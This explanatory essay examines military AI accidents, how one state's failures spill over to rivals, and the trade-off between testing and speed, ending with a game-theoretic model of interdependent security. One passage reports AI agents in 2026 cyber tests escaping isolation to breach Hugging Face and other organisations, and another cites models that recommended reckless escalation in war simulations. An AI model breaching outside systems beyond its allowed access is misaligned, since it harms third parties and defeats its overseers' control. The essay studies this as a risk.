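# Military AI accidents, rivals' failures and the trade-off between speed and safety

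## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A military AI accident is unintended harm caused by a military system that uses artificial intelligence. The fault may lie in the software, the people who operate it or its interaction with other systems, and the harm can extend beyond the state that owns the system. Suppose rival states A and B both station AI-enabled air defences along their shared border. The software sorts radar tracks into aircraft, missiles and clutter, and shows a crew what to fire at. A tests its system for two years in all weather before deploying it, while B tests for only one summer before deploying its own. In the first winter storm, B's software misidentifies an airliner over A's territory as an incoming missile. The crew has less than a minute to object but doesn't, and the battery fires.

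A's citizens died even though A's own system had no part in this. So one question is whether a careful state can control its accident risk just by building better systems. *Spillover risk* is the chance that one state's accident harms another. *Separability* is the degree to which a state's exposure to military AI accidents depends only on its own systems and choices. If separability were complete, A could ignore how B tests its systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has argued that a state's own care does not protect it from other states' accidents.

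The other question is whether A should keep testing while its rival does not, or move sooner to *fielding*, which means putting a system into operational use by military units. A tested for two years, and for most of that time B had new air defences at the border and A did not. The answers to the two questions affect each other. If most of the danger to A comes from B's systems, two years of testing protects A less than it seems to. If A cuts its tests short to keep up, B's citizens will face danger from a rival's insufficiently tested systems, as A's citizens already do.

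### What militaries use AI for in 2026

Armed forces now use AI to read intelligence, pick out targets, steer drones, run cyber operations and plan. Much of the public record is American. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Department of Defense had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026).

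Maven is the best known of them. It began in 2017 as a way to help analysts search drone footage. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) explains that it has since grown into a targeting and battle-management system. Maven combines satellite imagery, sensor data and troop positions, flags possible targets and gives commanders options for striking them. In a memo of 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become an official programme with long-term funding. US forces used it in thousands of strikes on Iran over about three weeks that spring, according to a Reuters report that the Croatian outlet tportal relayed in *Pentagon prelomio*. By September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

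How much the targeting itself relies on AI is harder to establish. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that developing targets still relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and human investigation. The Journal's account appeared in Hindustan Times as *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. His statement can be true even if software takes part in thousands of strikes, since the software may do anything from finding the target to matching it with an aircraft.

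Other projects are less famous and perhaps more typical. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, relays a GAO review of ten of them. The US Army plans to give its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle sensors that detect and track enemy drones. Special Operations Command is developing software that lets air and sea drones from different makers work together autonomously. Cyber Command is building a system of AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task without being instructed at each one) for cyber operations, and the Marine Corps is testing agents to help small units that have lost contact with headquarters. Some uses are closer to office work. In November 2026, an Army captain said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber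 task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

Few of these systems resemble a robot that chooses whom to kill, and this leaves a gap in the rules. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. An accident can start with a bad recommendation as easily as with a bad shot, so the definition at the start of this section covers both.

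### What counts as an accident

Intent distinguishes an accident from a deliberate attack, misuse or sabotage. In a deliberate attack, the state means to do the harm and the system works. In misuse, someone with access uses the system for a purpose that its owner or the law forbids. In sabotage, an outsider corrupts the system so that it fails. *AI and International Security* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), groups the technology's risks along similar lines, with separate headings for safety problems inherent in the technology, cybersecurity, and human–machine interaction. Accidents fall under the safety and human–machine headings, and sabotage falls under cybersecurity.

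These distinctions are easier to define than to apply to an incident at the border. B's software might have misread the airliner because of snow, or because a third party had fed it false signals. A would see the same wreckage either way, and even B might need weeks to find out which had happened.

To call an event a military AI accident, one has to know what part the AI played in it. In February 2026 a US strike in Iran hit a girls' school that the United States had mistaken for a military target, and killed more than 100 people, dozens of them children. According to the same Hindustan Times story, planning for the strike had involved an AI targeting system, and the US government has not released the findings of its investigation. If the software misidentified the building, or if analysts trusted an outdated label that it displayed, this was a military AI accident. If people made the mistake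 from other material and the software only helped to schedule the aircraft, it was a military accident but not an AI accident. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

Operators' errors count as accidents too. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, cites two incidents in 2003 in which the highly automated US Patriot air defence system fired on friendly forces. Humans were in the loop both times and failed to stop the system from firing. Scharre attributes such failures partly to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than they should.

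AI might also prevent accidents. Scharre grants that automation could in principle make strikes more precise and spare civilians, much as autopilots made airliners safer. For Maven, at least, there is so far no public proof of this. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reported no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that the software is to blame, because the number and kind of strikes also affect how many people die.

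### Why machine-learning systems are hard to test

Engineers use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to check that a system works as intended, both before and during use. They verify a system by comparing it with its written specification. They validate it by finding out whether a system that meets the specification does the job its users need.

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, and other programmers can read them to check what it will do. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data, and nobody can tell in advance from reading it how it will handle an input unlike those it has met. Scharre calls such systems brittle because they perform well within the bounds of their training but can fail suddenly just outside them. His example is AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at Go in 2016 but reportedly could not play well on a board of a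 different size.

Developers usually respond by collecting more data. By 2019, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. Militaries have no comparable source of data, because wars are rare and the next one will differ from the last. They can test on ranges and in simulators, but those tests can only include situations their designers have thought of.

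An example with invented figures shows how a test result can mislead when wartime use differs from the trials. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided the trials resemble those uses. But if 5 per cent of wartime cases are of a kind that no trial included, and the system fails in half of those, its wartime failure rate is at least 2.5 per cent. That is 25 times the rate the trials seemed to rule out. Another 3,000 trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

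In war, an enemy works to enlarge the unfamiliar 5 per cent, which a carmaker meets only by bad luck. Scharre describes how an enemy can poison the data a system learns from or feed it inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. Ordinary camouflage and decoys serve the same purpose. An enemy who finds one input that fools the system will use it repeatedly, so the failure rate in war depends partly on what the enemy does, and no peacetime trial can measure it.

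Finding a failure does not always lead to a fix, either. The inner workings of these systems are opaque, so engineers may be unable to say why one failed. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, adds that existing methods of making AI more robust tend to reduce performance and may solve one problem while worsening another.

A human check is the obvious safeguard, but it can fail, as it did with the Patriot crews. It also takes time. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can confirm them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

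Official reviews in the United States have raised these difficulties for years, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) collects several of them. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2017 that it was not clear whether existing AI could be verified and validated with the usual engineering methods. The RAND Corporation found in 2019 that the Pentagon's checks were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". The National Security Commission on AI concluded that the military would need an entirely new type of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

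These verdicts are old by the standards of the field, and today's systems are much less narrow than the ones Scharre described in 2019. Officers can now question Maven in ordinary language, for example. This weakens the AlphaGo example, but it weakens the argument about data much less, because even a more general system has not been trained on data from the war it is about to be used in. A more recent paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), still lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

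### The security dilemma and inadvertent escalation

The security dilemma, an older idea from the study of war, helps explain why one state's choices about testing concern its rivals. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, summed it up as "policies which increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others". If state A builds new air defences, they protect A but also make state B's air force less effective, which gives B a reason to hurry its own programme. Scharre's 2021 article cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's caution that a rival's loss of security need not be bad for the state that causes it, and may even deter an attack. The damage comes from how the rival responds. These effects can occur without an arms race, a term scholars usually reserve for abnormally fast growth in military spending or forces.

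Inadvertent escalation here means that a conflict starts or grows although no leader decided that it should. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, used the term more narrowly for pressure towards nuclear use that arises as a by-product of conventional land, sea and air fighting, and he distinguished it from "mindless accident". CSET likewise distinguishes accidental escalation, which might follow when an AI-enabled operation sets off unforeseen failures, from inadvertent escalation, in which a faulty system gives decision-makers bad information. The broader definition covers both, and B's missile could lead to either.

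How often such things happen is disputed. Truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, and few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorization. If that record is a guide, the downed airliner would more likely cause a crisis than a war. The record is less reassuring about a war already under way, where policymakers have already authorized fighting and the question is how far it will spread.

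### Dueling risks

"Dueling risks" is a label for A's second problem. A will have accidents if it fields its system too early, but it may face a better-armed rival if it fields the system too late. More testing lowers the first risk and raises the second.

People who accept both risks still disagree about which is larger. In his 2019 Foreign Affairs essay *Killer Apps*, Scharre argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone into deploying unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, wrote a year later that the one thing worse than fearing AI was fearing not having it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which GAO says seeks to prioritize speed, is closer to Roper's view.

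Neither side can look up the answer. A does not know its own system's wartime failure rate, for the reasons given above, and it knows even less about B's system or how large a lead B gained by starting early. The two risks are also not always opposed. Scharre observes that a system that fails in war may cause an accident or may merely be useless. A hurried system can do both. B's batteries reached the border first, but if their software mistakes an airliner for a missile in a snowstorm, it may also dismiss a real missile as clutter.

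## How one state's military AI failure can harm another

### Danzig's argument

Richard Danzig made the case for worrying about other states' accidents in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Scharre works. He wrote it for American defence officials and accepted their reasons for wanting better weapons than any potential adversary, disputing only their assumption that military superiority would make the country secure.

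Danzig starts with accidents at home. New military technologies are complex, opaque and untried, and they interact with one another. He infers from the record of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems that these technologies will produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", behaviours that nobody designed and that appear only when the parts work together. In *An Irresistible Force Meets a Moveable Object*, Danzig (2017) had offered a dark view of technology and world order as one among many possible futures. In 2018 he was less tentative, writing that the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions.

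Military superiority is meant to protect a state through deterrence, because a rival that expects to lose has less reason to attack. Deterrence, however, is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". State A's stronger air force may dissuade state B's generals from starting a war, but it has no effect on whether B's air-defence software mistakes an airliner for a missile in a snowstorm.

Danzig holds that rivals almost always acquire a new military technology soon after its inventor does. Each new owner adds systems that can fail and ways for systems to interact. He also expects the new owners' safety standards to be less ambitious and less well funded than America's. He concludes that progress towards superiority should increase the risk of losing control. Nobody can reliably estimate by how much, and he sees no apparent way to eliminate the risk or even keep it from growing.

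His view of rivals' standards is an expectation, not a finding, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if B is exactly as careful as A, B's systems add accidents that A cannot prevent. The argument depends more on where B got the technology. If B's engineers would have built the same software without A's example, A's restraint would not have protected A from the accident.

Danzig thinks keeping a human in the loop helps little and will help less over time. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which is based on an interview with him, this is because operators are not an independent check on their computers. Missile crews do not see missiles, and pilots rarely see enemy fighters. They see a screen on which computers have combined data from many sensors. B's crew had less than a minute to object, but they might not have recognized the airliner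 on that screen even in ten minutes.

Danzig therefore wants militaries to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems from the start so that failures do less damage. His most demanding recommendation is that the United States help its opponents control their own systems, because what others release by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs". It would do this through agreed reporting, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties.

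Nuclear testing has already caused this kind of harm, which a state cannot prevent by making its own weapons safer. In 1954 Castle Bravo, an American test at Bikini Atoll, had a larger yield than expected and contaminated more than 600 people. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had declared, and one of its crew died that year.

*When is a "Search" minus the Quantum Theory, for Law Professors* (2018), a page of posts by a cyber-policy blogger, includes an objection to Danzig's report. The blogger agreed that a human in the loop will not work, but argued that the United States is in a race and cannot leave it by slowing technology down. This seems to miss most of Danzig's proposals, which concern how states design their systems and what they tell each other. Danzig has since pressed for more speed in at least one field. In ChinaTalk's *Richard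 Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed". Wanting one state to move faster is consistent with wanting another to have fewer accidents.

Danzig's argument leaves open how an accident in one state can harm another. This can happen in several ways, some of which a state can prevent much more easily than others. The cases that follow, from 1983, 2010, 2017 and 2022, involved conventional software or human mistakes, not machine learning. They are good evidence of how harm spreads between states, but not of how often AI would cause it.

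### A weapon that crosses the border

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down about 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The missile was unarmed and nobody died. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, quotes a Pakistani military spokesman who said the missile's path had endangered passenger flights in both countries' airspace.

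India first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, as DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) recorded two days later. In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers and said their departure from standard procedure had led to the launch. India did not mention AI in either explanation.

That missile's launch depended on how an Indian unit carried out its maintenance, not on Pakistan's safety record. Pakistan could at most have limited the damage, for instance by intercepting the missile or diverting air traffic, and it had only minutes to do so. Separability is close to zero for this kind of failure.

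AI could make such accidents rarer or more common. Software might block a launch when a crew skips a step. But if the software in every battery has the same flaw, it will keep misidentifying aircraft until someone notices and switches it off, whereas a person who misidentifies one aircraft may do better with the next.

Engineers can limit the damage in advance by restricting where a weapon may fly or making it shut itself down. Danzig's example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, which its makers had set to stop working after a certain time. Stuxnet still infected computers in many other countries before then. The weapon's owner has to install these safeguards, and another state can ask for them but usually cannot check that the owner has installed them.

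A cyber system can reach into another country without a missile. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined the attack. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Agents from AI companies also reached an Australian government portal that year.

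These were civilian systems, and the companies had not meant them to touch outside organisations. The Australian case is the closest to this section's subject because it affected a government. Together, the incidents are the best evidence so far that accidents with modern AI agents can harm or involve outsiders who had no say in the tests, but they don't show how often military systems would have such accidents. A military cyber unit might supervise its agents more closely than these companies did. However, it would also have reasons to send them into foreign networks on purpose, where a smaller error could cause unintended harm.

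### An accident mistaken for an attack

Even if an accident with B's military AI does little damage, A's leaders may mistake it for an attack and retaliate. B's leaders, who ordered no attack, will then see the retaliation as an unprovoked strike on their forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites researcher Chris Meserole's warning that a military AI accident interpreted as aggression would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate.

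The Indian launch is some evidence against the strongest form of that warning. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and have fought three wars, and an Indian missile landed in Pakistan. Pakistan condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation in public, according to Gluck (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*. But the circumstances were about as favourable as they could be. Kimball points out that relations were fairly calm and that the missile carried no nuclear warhead, hit no military target and killed nobody. The case is weak evidence of how a state would respond to a missile that killed soldiers while both armies were mobilising.

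India also took 48 hours to confirm officially what had happened. A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile flight tests and to keep those tests away from the border. It does not cover cruise missiles such as BrahMos, and advance notice would not be possible for an accidental launch.

A prompt and believable admission could stop this path, but only if the owner knows its system was responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a foreign defence ministry and the owner an army, the army could have spent those four days denying the attack in good faith.

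Even if B promptly and truthfully admits an accident, A's leaders may not believe it. If opaque software makes accidents more plausible, it also gives B a better excuse for a deliberate strike, and A's leaders know this. To convince them, B would have to offer evidence it would rather keep secret, such as system logs or access for investigators, and that might show A how B's air defences work.

### A false warning or bad advice

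A system can also cause an attack without firing anything, by giving leaders false information. Leaders then order the strike intentionally, so the accident is the false information they acted on.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly have consisted of five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. How close the world came to war is disputed, because Petrov did not control any missiles and others would have had to decide on a response. But a Soviet strike in response to the false alarm would have killed Americans, and a better American warning system would not have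 saved them.

Petrov had a second source, the ground radar, and his own idea of what an attack should look like. A system that merges satellite and radar data into one verdict could remove the radar as a separate check. An officer who sees only "attack, 97 per cent" cannot tell that one sensor reports missiles and another does not. Merging the data might also have corrected the error before it reached Petrov. The outcome depends on how the designers treat disagreement between sensors.

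Some states might remove the officer too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to allow retaliation even if an American strike had killed the leadership. The paper suggests that automating nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, though it accepts that delegation to AI might also make decisions more rational. It adds that there is not yet any equivalent, for AI more advanced than humans, of the procedures the superpowers developed over decades to manage the risk of nuclear war.

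Bad advice from an AI system can also lead a state to attack the wrong country. Breaking Defense describes a hypothetical cybersecurity system that wrongly attributes a North Korean virus attack on the American power grid to Russia. A human still decides whether to retaliate, but may do so against a country that had no part in the attack and did not own the software that failed.

Since then, militaries have gained access to language models that can recommend a whole course of action. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which models in simulated military planning tended towards pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation, often without a clear strategic reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also claims that AI systems consistently recommend more aggressive action than human strategists do. Rivera's experiments cannot support that comparison, because language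 models ran all the invented countries and no humans played. The models date from 2023 and are long out of date, but the experiments show that a model can be fluent about strategy and still give reckless advice, which is a good reason to test any successor for the same fault.

Only B, the state that receives the AI's advice, can apply most of the remedies. CSET recommends that militaries give AI narrow questions, have people interpret an adversary's intent, and involve senior decision-makers in testing so that they learn to recognise failures. A can avoid border exercises that B's software might misread, but it would need to know what the software tends to misread.

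A state might attack even if its warning system never gives a wrong answer. CSET describes a state that discovers, when war already seems likely, that an enemy has compromised one of its AI systems. Its leaders no longer know which of their forces will work or survive, and they may decide to strike while they still can.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Suppose A's patrol drones spread out whenever a radar tracks them, which makes them harder to hit. B's air defences treat this as a likely attack and switch on more radars, and A's drones respond by calling for support. Each system does what its designers specified and could have passed every test its owner gave it, because the failure arises only when the two interact.

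Financial markets have had a failure of this kind. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. In a joint report that September, US regulators traced the fall to a mutual fund's program for selling futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to fill. The programs followed fixed rules, and the regulators did not attribute the crash to machine learning.

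The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Both remedies would be hard to apply to two armed forces, because nobody has the authority to pause both and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed. Some writers call the military version of such a crash a "flash war". There is no well-documented case of one between states, so the market crash is an analogy for how it might happen.

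Military systems can draw states into a wider war even without computers, as in Danzig's example from 1914. Germany's rail plans for moving its army were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no. That crisis lasted weeks, during which leaders exchanged telegrams and could have stopped. Automated forces could escalate in a similar way before ministers had time to intervene.

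A has more control over this path than over a stray missile. A loop needs both sides to react, so A can break it by programming its drones to hold their position, or to wait for a person, when they meet something ambiguous. The drones would then respond more slowly to a real attack. Testing is harder, because B keeps its software secret and A can only test its drones against a guess at how that software behaves.

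### Tools that leak or get stolen

Two cyberattacks in 2017 did damage in many countries using a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency, and neither depended on AI. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, along with others, in April. In May a program called WannaCry, which used the tool, locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A second program, NotPetya, used the same tool in June, and Western governments attributed it to the Russian military. It struck Ukraine first but spread to companies around the world, some of them Russian, and the White House put the damage at about 10 billion dollars.

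WannaCry was a deliberate attack, so it does not count as an accident under the definitions used here. The United States contributed by losing control of a weapon that someone else then used. NotPetya's spread looks more like a spillover, assuming its makers did not want to hit Russian firms.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has tried to consider this risk when deciding whether to start a project. Danzig's report reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny used as the agency's director. One question is how long a major competitor would need to weaponise the technology after learning of it. Another is, "If the technology is leaked, stolen, or copied, would we regret having developed it?" The checklist also covers how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the programme and whether defences could be developed first.

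AI makes the question harder to answer because a trained model is a file. A thief can copy it without removing the original, and the owner cannot recall the copy. The thief may also get the model without the test records, the manuals or the trained crews. For example, state A may have tested a targeting system for use in deserts and know that it fails in mountains. A thief who takes only the file and uses it in mountains would have a less safe system than A has, because the thief would not know about the failure.

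The new owner need not be a great power. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that smaller wars make people more likely to deploy AI they cannot sufficiently control, or to give it dangerous powers, where failures are hard to detect and correct. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses and says there is little direct historical or empirical evidence for it.

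Potential victims can protect themselves against leaked cyber tools. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw in March 2017, before the leak, and computers that had installed it were safe from WannaCry's main means of spreading. A state's exposure therefore depended partly on someone else's failure to keep the tool secret and partly on how well its own hospitals maintained their computers. Protection will not always be this easy, since a software update cannot stop a drone guided by a stolen model.

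### The same fault on both sides

Rivals may end up with the same software without stealing it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama for military use. Meta, an American company, lets anyone download the model, and within days of the report it announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies. Neither the report nor the announcement shows that anyone put Llama in a weapon or warning system, but both sides had the same family of models to build on.

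Two states whose warning systems share a fault are less able to correct each other's false alarms. Suppose A's and B's systems each mistake one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack (the figures are invented). If their errors are independent, both will misread the same event only about once in a million. When one side has a false alarm, the other will usually see no attack and can truthfully say so. If both systems inherited the same fault, they could misread the same event as often as once in 1,000. Each side would then see an attack and take the other's alert as confirmation.

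A single fault in widely used software can cause disruption in many countries at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty routine update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations in many countries. The fault was not in a learned model. Military systems may be less exposed to this kind of failure, because armed forces modify the software they buy and often keep it off the internet. However, modifying the software does not necessarily remove a fault in the underlying model.

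If A and B use the same model, thorough testing by A protects it only from failures in its own copy. When A's engineers find a fault, they can repair that copy, but A must then decide whether to tell B. Telling B would prevent an accident that might kill A's citizens, but it would also remove a weakness that A could exploit in a war. The National Security Agency faced a similar choice about the software flaw behind WannaCry, and kept the flaw secret until its tool for exploiting it had leaked.

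An accident could also be large enough to harm every state, no matter whose system failed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers the loss of control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that if such a system were powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, the harm from losing control of it would be correspondingly severe. States racing to build it might also choose quicker and more dangerous methods. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is, and many people doubt its premise.

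### Failures that mostly stay at home

Most military accidents harm only the state whose equipment failed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat had stalled and another had run into it. The accident damaged American boats and set back an American programme. China could not have changed that outcome by testing its own drone boats more or less carefully that year.

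Logistics errors also usually harm only the state that makes them. In August 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were on board. No AI was involved, but if planning software made a similar mistake today with spare parts or ammunition, the army that relied on it would run short or risk an explosion, and a rival might even benefit.

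Separability is high for these failures because their causes are also domestic. *Machine Failing* (2024) finds that, in military accidents involving software, choices by senior procurement officials and defence contractors were central to the risk. Human error contributed, but how officials and contractors had developed the systems "set end-users up to fail". A state can change how it buys and develops software without other states' agreement.

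Where a failure happens can still determine whether it affects another state. A drone that gets lost over a training range deep inside A will probably crash there, but one that gets lost on exercise near B may cross the border and look like a scout. If a logistics system confuses live and practice ammunition, the mistake affects only A unless someone fires a live round towards a neighbour.

Friendly fire mostly harms the force that causes it, but armies often fight beside allies, who can be hit too. In one of the 2003 Patriot incidents, an American battery shot down a British jet and killed both crew members.

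## What a state gains by making only its own systems safer

State A's testing of its own air defences does not make state B's more reliable. This separability raises three easily confused questions: whether B's accidents harm A, whether A can reduce that harm without B's help, and whether B's carelessness gives A less reason to be careful. The answers can differ. A may be badly exposed to B's accidents and still have almost as much reason to fix its own systems as it would if B were careful.

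### The risk that remains

Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year state A has a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident with its own military AI and a 2 per cent chance of being harmed by an accident with state B's. If the two risks are independent, A's chance of escaping both is 0.96 × 0.98, or 94.08 per cent, so its total risk is 5.92 per cent. If better testing cut A's own risk to 1 per cent, the total would fall to 2.98 per cent, and if A's systems were perfect, the 2 per cent risk from B's would remain.

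Testing has halved A's risk without B's help, which is a good result. But B's accidents made up about a third of the danger at the start and now make up about two-thirds. Eliminating its own remaining accidents would now help A about as much as halving the harm from B's, and the last 1 per cent is likely to be the hardest to remove.

A may be able to halve that harm on its own, because the 2 per cent is the chance that B has an accident multiplied by the chance that the accident harms A. If B has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident, for example, and one such accident in five harms A, the risk to A is 2 per cent. A cannot change the 10 per cent, but if it routes airliners away from the border so that only one accident in ten harms it, its risk from B falls to 1 per cent. How much A can reduce its risk depends on how the harm reaches it. It can do much more about a leaked hacking tool,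 for instance, than about a stray missile.

State A cut its own accident risk by 3 percentage points, but its total risk fell by only 2.94 points. The remaining 0.06 points are the chance that A's testing prevents an accident of its own in a year when an accident by B harms A anyway.

### How a careless rival changes the calculation

Kunreuther and Heal (2003) built a model around this small discount in *Interdependent Security*. They asked whether an airline has enough reason to screen its passengers' bags when unscreened bags from other airlines may end up on its planes. Their example was Pan Am flight 103, which blew up over Lockerbie in 1988. The bag with the bomb had started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

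In the model, two parties independently decide whether to spend *c* on safety. A party that does not spend it has a probability *p* of causing itself a loss *L* and a probability *q* of causing the other party the same loss. Spending *c* removes both of these risks but does not protect the party from the other's accidents.

If B pays, A's only danger is its own accidents, which would cost it *pL* on average. A therefore pays if *c* is less than *pL*. If B does not pay, A's costs are:

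- *c* + *qL* if A pays, since B's accidents can still harm it;
- *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* if A does not pay.

The factor (1 − *p*) avoids counting the same loss twice, since a bag from B cannot destroy a plane that A's own unscreened bag has already destroyed. Comparing the two lines shows that A pays for screening only if *c* is less than *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, which is a stricter condition than before.

Take *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 100 and *c* = 19, figures adapted from the paper's own example. The two thresholds are then 18 and 20, and the cost of safety lies between them. The expected costs are:

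| | B invests in safety | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests in safety** | A 19, B 19 | A 29, B 20 |
| **A does not** | A 20, B 29 | A 28, B 28 |

If B invests, A should too, because it spends 19 to avoid an expected loss of 20. If B does not, the same 19 lowers A's expected loss by only 18, from 28 to 10, so A does better not to invest. B faces the same choice. The states may end up both investing or both not investing, and each outcome is what economists call a Nash equilibrium, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Both prefer the outcome in which both invest, since each then spends 19 instead of facing an expected loss of 28.

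A needs a reason to believe that B will invest, and it could create one by investing first. Once A has invested, B loses 19 if it invests and 20 if it doesn't, so B should follow if it can see what A has done. If B doesn't follow, A loses 29 instead of 28. A would thus risk 1 to gain 9, which is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than one chance in ten that B will follow. But B has to be able to see A's tests, which armies usually keep secret. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003) works out when one party's investment leads others to invest too, for parties that differ from one another. Most of this literature assumes that each party decides alone, but *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that parties with shared risks do cooperate in practice.

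### Why the discount is usually small

The two thresholds differ by *pqL*, the chance of one accident times the chance of the other times the loss. In the example the difference is 2 out of 20, and B's carelessness changes A's decision only because the cost of safety lies in that narrow gap. With the earlier risks of 4 and 2 per cent and the same loss of 100, perfect safety would be worth 4 to A if B were careful and 3.92 if B were careless. A programme that costs 3 is therefore worth buying whether B is careful or not, while one that costs 5 never is, at least for A's own protection.

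Danzig warns about other states' accidents, and he may be right that A cannot make itself safe alone. B's accidents leave A with a risk it cannot remove, but they barely reduce the value of removing the other risks, so his warning does not make A's own testing pointless.

Kunreuther and Heal also assume that investing removes all of a party's own risk, but no test of a machine-learning system can do that. Without this assumption, the discount for having a careless rival can stay the same. If testing cut A's risk from 20 per cent to 5, it would be worth 15 to A if its rival were careful and 13.5 if its rival were careless, which is again a discount of 10 per cent.

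The assumption that the loss counts only once matters much more. Two shot-down airliners are worse than one, and if the damage adds up, a careless A expects to lose *pL* + *qL*, or 30, while a careful A expects to lose 29. A should then invest in safety regardless of what B does. In the model, B's carelessness weakens A's reason to invest only because both accidents might happen, in which case the second adds no damage. That fits a nuclear war, which could hardly do a country the same damage twice, but not most of the accidents that armed forces have had. For those, the model, if anything, overstates how much a careless rival weakens the case for care.

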